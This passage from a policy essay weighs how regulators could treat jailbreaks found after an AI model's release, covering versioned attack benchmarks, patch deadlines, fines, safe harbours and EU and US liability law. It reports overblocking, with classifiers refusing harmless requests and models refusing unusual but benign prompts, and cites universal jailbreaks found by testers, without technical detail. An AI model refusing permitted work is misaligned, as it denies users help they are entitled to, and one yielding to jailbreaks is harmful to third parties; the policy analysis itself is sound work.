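In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) goes furthest by proposing that AI agents test products continuously. He argues that AI agents now find software flaws so quickly that a certificate under the Cyber Resilience Act can become outdated even if the product doesn't change. He cites data in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. His company develops agents for this kind of testing, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal. The data still support frequent testing, although the GPT-5.6 results suggest that automated tests would need human testers alongside them.

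### A versioned attack set

Every retest needs a set of attacks, and somebody has to decide when to add a new technique to it. One solution is to publish the set in numbered versions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that has developed this way, from version 0.5 through a set of classification rules called 0.7 to version 1.0, with 1.1 planned.

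Version 1.0 applies 12 known attacks to 264 prompts covering 11 kinds of harm. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, keeps the specific attacks secret so that developers can't train against them, but lets authorised auditors examine them. Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. These results exclude one of the 12 attacks because the automated judge couldn't handle it properly.

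The gap in version 0.5 was 19.8 points, but the change between versions doesn't show that models became safer, because they used different models, prompts, attacks and judges. A regulator that changes test versions would have the same problem, and should run both versions on the same model to tell a harder test from a weaker model.

The benchmark isn't ready to enforce a 1% limit. Compared with human labels, its automated judge marked 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. The benchmark also covers only known attacks made in a single message, so it would miss many of the long cyber tasks that worried testers of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

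Numbered versions of the attack set would nevertheless make it much easier to apply a robustness limit that is read as referring to the current set. A certificate could state that a model met the limit on version 1.0, and a rule could give developers 30 days to pass version 1.1 after its release. Everyone would then know when the old result stopped being enough. Serious jailbreaks would still need a separate, faster process, because attackers will use them before the next version is released.

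### Patches that block legitimate users

If a developer blocks too much to meet a tight deadline, harmless requests could stay blocked for months, because making a classifier precise can apparently take much longer than making it strict. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 launched with biology classifiers so broad that they blocked requests that were almost certainly harmless. In August, about two months after the launch, the company narrowed them to let many more of these requests through.

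Overblocking can also make a model look more robust than it is. Three models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may be reacting to the style of a jailbreak rather than the harmful request inside it. A model that refuses anything unusual would do well on that test, but it would also refuse users whose requests are unusual but harmless.

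A cap on refusals of harmless requests, like China's, would discourage this. During an active attack, the regulator might let the developer exceed the cap for a few weeks. The developer would then have one deadline for blocking the jailbreak and a later one for restoring legitimate use.

### Models with released weights

No patch deadline can work for downloaded copies of a model, since the developer can't update them. People with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and then they don't need a jailbreak.

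In the simple model, the first serious attack puts such a copy over its limit permanently. The chance that this has happened within t months is 1 − e^(−0.5t), or about 95% for six months. Retesting yearly, quarterly or monthly would make no difference, because the developer could do nothing about a failure.

A patch deadline could still apply to companies that host an open-weight model for others. They can add classifiers, suspend accounts and switch to a newer version, as OpenAI and Anthropic can with their own models. For everyone else's copies, the regulator would have to decide before release whether the model is acceptable with its safeguards removed.

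## Whether an attack found later should count as a violation

A regulator can retest often and set short patch deadlines without deciding whether a new attack means the developer has broken the rules. That decision determines whether the developer pays a fine. It can also affect whether victims get compensation, although a separate body of law governs compensation.

### Five possible rules

The table applies each rule to the example model on the same timeline as before: a launch on 1 March, a report of the new technique on 5 July, and an update on 20 July that leaves modified versions above the 1% limit.

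| Rule | When the developer is in violation | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | Never, if the model passed at approval | No violation |
| Strict rule | As soon as any attack exceeds the limit | Violation |
| Knowledge rule | If it knew or should have known of the attack at release | Probably no violation, if it tested thoroughly |
| Deadline rule | If it misses the patch deadline | Depends on the deadline and on whether modified versions count |
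| Order rule | Never for the attack itself, but the regulator may order a fix or suspension | No violation, unless it defies an order |

The strict rule needs a start date for the violation. If the violation begins when someone reports the attack, it lasts 15 days, until the update. If it begins when the model goes on sale, because the weakness was there all along, it lasts 141 days. At $1 million a day, the top rate in the July FRONTIER Act for breaches of specific duties, the fine would be $15 million or $141 million. The fine would keep growing after 20 July if the modified versions count.

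Under the deadline rule, a 14-day limit would have expired on 19 July, so the developer would have been one day late. A 60-day limit like the FDA's would leave the developer time to deal with the modified versions as well.

An order can cost a company more than a fine, as may have happened to Anthropic over Fable 5, even though the order rule sounds the second mildest, after the approval rule.

### The rule each case comes nearest to

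| Case | Nearest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria and FIPS 140 | Approval | A later attack does not make the certificate false |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Knowledge at launch, then deadline | The launch test covers known vulnerabilities, and the maker must then patch "without delay" |
| EUCC | Deadline | The holder must propose a fix or lose the certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Order, then deadline | An authority can demand a correction within 15 working days |
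| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Knowledge | A fine requires intent or negligence, including after release |
| China's 2025 standard | Deadline | The provider must correct problems promptly |
| FDA guidance | Deadline | A fix within 60 days helps the maker avoid a formal report |
| US car defects | Deadline | The maker has five working days to report a defect |
| UN Regulation 155 | Order | The authority can require a remedy |
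| Claude Fable 5 | Order | Commerce threatened penalties only for disobeying |
| MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft | Order | The government or a court could stop a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Order | It adds liability for some harm to third parties |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Order for developers, nearly strict for assessors | An assessor loses its licence unless it can blame the developer |

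None of these regimes fines a developer just because someone has found a new attack. The US law on cars that fail a federal standard comes closest to a strict rule for manufacturers, but a manufacturer that took reasonable care has a defence to its ban on sales.

No rule of this kind applied to GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6, so in practice their situation was closest to the approval rule, except that neither model had been approved. Under a knowledge rule, GPT-5.6 would be harder to defend than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI launched it knowing that AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks.

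### Who should bear the cost

Legal scholars have mostly debated this as a question of compensation. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

The main argument for strict liability is that developers are best placed to prevent the harm. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, points out that developers can choose among many precautions, from changing a system's design to doing more red-teaming, and that they know more than regulators about which ones work. Victims often have no dealings with the developer, so they can't demand a safer product or switch to a competitor, and they bear any losses the developer doesn't pay for.

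Weil also argues that companies have little reason to keep improving safety once they have approval. This is a strong criticism of the approval rule, because the example model's developer could ignore the July report without penalty under that rule.

In an earlier essay, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) adds that negligence would only push companies to adopt well-established safety practices, whereas strict liability would also reward them for inventing new ones. That matters for jailbreaks, since no established practice stops them all. He was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who gave tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) a smaller role in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* and worried that strict liability would hinder innovation.

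Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since written the fullest defence of negligence, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a crypto wallet and empty it. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, even though it resulted from good teaching. Ramakrishnan also argues that AI models give society many benefits that developers aren't paid for. If developers had to pay for all the harm, they might hold back useful abilities.

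Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits directly and still charge for the harm. For jailbreaks, a simpler reply is that the programming tutor didn't get past any safeguard, so a strict rule covering only answers the developer was supposed to block wouldn't apply to it.

Ramakrishnan's survey of the field shows how many positions lie between these two:

- Scherer would generally apply strict liability to AI that a regulator has not certified as safe.
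- Henson defends strict liability for catastrophic harm.
- Ayres and Balkin prefer negligence, for its flexibility.
- Sharma and Choi suggest a professional standard of care, like the one for doctors.
- Abraham and Sharkey would use different rules for different harms.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) comes closest to applying the approval rule to compensation. Under this proposal, developers could opt into certification by private bodies that the government oversees, in exchange for protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A jailbreak is a typical case of customer misuse, so how quickly a certificate goes out of date would matter a great deal to victims.

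Weil's arguments support compensation better than they support fines. Compensation grows with the harm, so a developer can use it to estimate roughly how much prevention is worth. A fine for exceeding 1% would be the same whether a researcher found the jailbreak or a criminal gang had been using it for a month.

Weil wants some payments to exceed the harm when an accident could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system injures 100 people in a drug trial, causing $100,000 of harm to each, and a court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million, which is 200 times the actual harm. The same reasoning could apply to someone who used a universal jailbreak for a small crime. But Weil acknowledges that US courts normally require malice or recklessness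 for such awards and have been reluctant to allow high multiples of the actual harm.

The practical advantage of strict fines is that they reward fast patching without anyone having to prove carelessness. In the previous section's simple model, a developer with a reporting channel is over its limit 24% of the time if it patches in 14 days and 64% of the time if it takes 60. At $1 million a day, its fines would total about $88 million a year with the faster patching and $234 million with the slower. Patching faster would save it about $146 million a year, but it would still pay $88 million for attacks it may have had no way to foresee.

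### Fair notice

A developer can't test its model against an attack that nobody has invented. In its June statement on Fable 5, Anthropic said it suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance, and that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually. If so, a rule that counted every later jailbreak as a violation would sooner or later put every developer in breach. The regulator would then have to choose which ones to fine, and after the Fable 5 dispute, companies would have reason to worry about how it chose.

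The best reply is that a published limit and fine give developers notice of the cost, even if they can't predict which attack will come. They can budget for the fine as they would for a tax. This argument works for a modest daily fine, but not if exceeding the limit makes it illegal to sell the model.

The deadline rule mostly avoids the problem because the developer's duty begins when the developer learns of the attack. The order rule gives developers less notice than it seems to, unless the law specifies in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify an order. Anthropic wanted any such power to follow a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

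### What a developer should have known

The knowledge rule is meant to avoid holding a developer responsible for what no one could foresee. But its effect depends on how broadly a court or regulator describes what the developer should have foreseen.

*Acting with AI* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that AI failures can be foreseeable as a class even when the specific failure is not. According to the paper, this helps to establish a duty of care but does not settle how to divide the blame among several parties. For jailbreaks, the argument is too broad. Every developer knows that someone will find a new jailbreak, so if foreseeing the class were enough, the knowledge rule would turn into the strict rule. If the developer had to foresee the exact technique, an attack found later would almost never count, and the knowledge rule would turn into the approval rule.

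A better test is how much effort a competent team would have needed to find the attack at release, using the methods available then. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A developer might argue in court that a user who jailbreaks its model breaks the chain of causation and is solely responsible for the harm. The paper would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise developers with weak safeguards could rely on it too.

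By this test, OpenAI should probably have found a jailbreak like the one AISI found in GPT-5.5 in six hours, even allowing for AISI's skill and access. Missing a jailbreak that took a good team several hundred hours to find would be more excusable.

It is hard to judge in hindsight how difficult an attack was to find, since a technique often looks obvious once someone has explained it. A regulator could give the original version of the model to testers who don't know the technique and see how long they take to find it. The developer would have to keep that version and its classifiers, and the testers would have to avoid methods invented since certification. This would be expensive, so it only makes sense for serious cases.

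### Whether penalties discourage developers from looking

Suppose a serious jailbreak carries a $15 million fine, and there is a 30% chance that an outsider will reveal it if the developer doesn't look for it. A developer that doesn't look pays $4.5 million on average. A developer that finds the jailbreak and reports it pays the full $15 million. It could instead fix the jailbreak quietly and pay nothing, but then other developers with the same weakness wouldn't hear about it.

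Ramakrishnan thinks this is a serious flaw in tort liability generally, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. In his summary for The ALI Adviser, he calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects. He proposes regulation before harm occurs, with the government or neutral experts checking that developers are investigating properly.

Developers seem to care about liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism. Anthropic had opposed it from the start.

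The knowledge rule may discourage developers from looking for new jailbreaks even more than the strict rule does, because a developer's own test records can prove what it knew. Avoiding tests helps a developer less under the strict rule, since ignorance is no defence.

A safe harbour, a promise not to penalise conduct that meets set conditions, would deal with much of this. The regulator could waive the fine for any jailbreak that the developer found itself or accepted from an outsider, reported within a few days and fixed by the deadline. In the example, the expected fine would then be zero for looking for the jailbreak and $4.5 million for not looking. The FDA has a similar arrangement with device makers, although it waives enforcement of a reporting duty rather than a fine.

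The safe harbour should not cover jailbreaks the developer knew about at release. Otherwise, a company could launch a weak model, report its weaknesses the same day and be immune. The safe harbour also should not block victims' claims.

People who find jailbreaks need protection too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks developers' usage policies, and that existing protections for security researchers may not clearly apply. A developer could hardly claim credit for accepting outside reports if it could ban or sue the people who sent them.

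With a safe harbour this broad, the strict rule would differ little from the deadline rule. The two would differ mainly when a developer learned of an attack only after criminals had used it or someone had published it. A fine in those cases would keep some pressure on developers to search for attacks, which the deadline rule does not do.

### Reports from rivals

A strict rule would also let a company get a competitor fined by finding a jailbreak. Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models. Investors could also profit by betting against a developer's shares, as Muddy Waters hoped to do with St. Jude.

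It would be a mistake to ignore jailbreak reports from rivals, because rivals are some of the best testers and a jailbreak works just as well if the person who found it had a bad motive. A regulator could require a company that reports a jailbreak in a rival's model to try the same technique on its own models and disclose the results. Amazon reportedly found the same behaviour in its own models. If officials knew that on 11 June, they should have been less alarmed about Fable 5 in particular.

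Independent testing before any penalty would also help. Rivals have less incentive to report jailbreaks under the deadline rule, because the developer only has to fix the reported jailbreak by the deadline to avoid a penalty.

### Over-blocking

If a developer faces a penalty for every harmful answer that gets through but none for the harmless requests it blocks, it will block too much. Anthropic said that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad even before the company added the classifier that helped get the model back on sale.

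The best reply uses Weil's distinction between customers and third parties. A customer whose harmless request is blocked can complain or leave, so the developer already has a commercial reason to fix the problem. A third party harmed by a jailbreak has no such influence, so a rule that penalises only harmful answers adds an incentive that the market doesn't provide.

This is only partly right, because a helpful model also benefits people who aren't customers. When a defender uses a model to fix a flaw in widely used software, millions of people who never paid the developer are safer. A cap on refusals would protect some of that benefit, provided the test included security work.

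### Compensation in the EU

A regulatory violation and a duty to compensate can each exist without the other. A developer may owe a fine for missing a patch deadline even if nobody has used the jailbreak, and it may owe compensation to someone who was hurt even if it followed every rule.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without requiring victims to prove fault. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December", because the original would have excluded products first sold on 9 December. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out before then, so the directive doesn't cover them unless a later substantial modification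 turns them into new products.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) clearly covers AI. The preamble to the approved version counts software as a product even when people use it through the cloud. The directive therefore covers browser-only chatbots, which usually fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court normally judges this as of the moment the product went on the market. But if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, the court judges it as of the moment that control ends. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so for a hosted model that moment could be the day the developer retires it. This rule is much closer to the current-set reading of a robustness limit than to the fixed-set reading.

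One of the two defences that matter most for a jailbreak found later frees a manufacturer from liability if the manufacturer proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if the developer did not have it. Member states may remove this defence in some cases.

The other defence is that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. A developer might argue that its model was safe enough in March and became unsafe only when attackers learned the new technique. The developer loses this defence if the defect results from a lack of updates that were needed to maintain safety and were within its control to supply. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply them may have to pay for the resulting damage.

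Suppose the example model goes on sale on 1 March 2027, and a criminal uses the new technique in an attack that injures a hospital patient.

| Date of the attack | Likely position |
|---|---|
| 1 June, before anyone reports the technique | The developer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect |
| 12 July, a week after the report | That argument is much weaker, but a court may doubt that people could expect a patch so soon |
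| 1 September, if the developer has released no update | The developer probably has neither defence |

The result for 1 June depends on whether the defect is the particular technique or the model's general weakness to jailbreaks. Everyone in the field knew about the general weakness in March, so the developer has a reasonable case only if the defect is the technique. Even then, the patient's lawyer could argue that someone discovered the technique a month later with much the same knowledge.

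The criminal's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability, because the directive rules out a reduction when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Its preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The developer's better argument would be that a model isn't defective merely because a determined criminal can misuse it.

The choice among the five rules affects these cases because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. If the 1% limit were such a requirement, the patient would benefit from the presumption on all three dates under the strict rule, but only after the developer had missed the deadline under the deadline rule. A strict rule would therefore make claims easier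 to win even if the regulator set the fine at zero.

Releasing an update or a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, and a recall doesn't create a presumption of defect either. Both rules sensibly avoid punishing developers for fixing problems.

Many victims of jailbreaks would get no compensation under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data not used for work. An injured patient could claim, but a hospital could not recover the cost of restoring its computers. Purely financial losses don't qualify, so a person who lost their savings to a hacker would have to rely on national law.

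The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

### Compensation and the duty to warn in the US

US law on this is less settled and varies by state. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many judges, was still discussing a draft of its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026.

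Even if courts treat AI models as products, developers' liability may not be very strict in practice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that US "strict" product liability has moved closer to negligence for defects in a product's design or warnings. A victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. The victim of a jailbreak might therefore have to show that the developer could have used a better classifier without making the model much less useful.

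The nearest US equivalent to the EU's rule on missing updates is the post-sale duty to warn. The American Law Institute included it in its 1998 restatement of product liability law, according to Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016). A seller can be liable for not warning about a danger after the sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. That depends on how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning, and whether those people can act on it.

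Not all states follow the restatement. New Jersey's statute covers dangers that a manufacturer discovers, or reasonably should discover, after the product leaves its control, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had to ask the parties to argue whether that state would recognise the duty.

Manufacturers dislike the duty because it has no obvious end. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes Henderson and Twerski, the professors who drafted the restatement, calling it "timeless" and a "monster duty". Opponents also point out that owners are hard to trace because products change hands. These objections are weaker for a developer that hosts its own model, since it can contact every account holder and the duty would matter little once it had retired the model.

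But a warning to users, like the FDA's customer notices, would do little for a victim such as the hospital patient. Patching the model would protect people better, and a duty to warn does not by itself require a patch.
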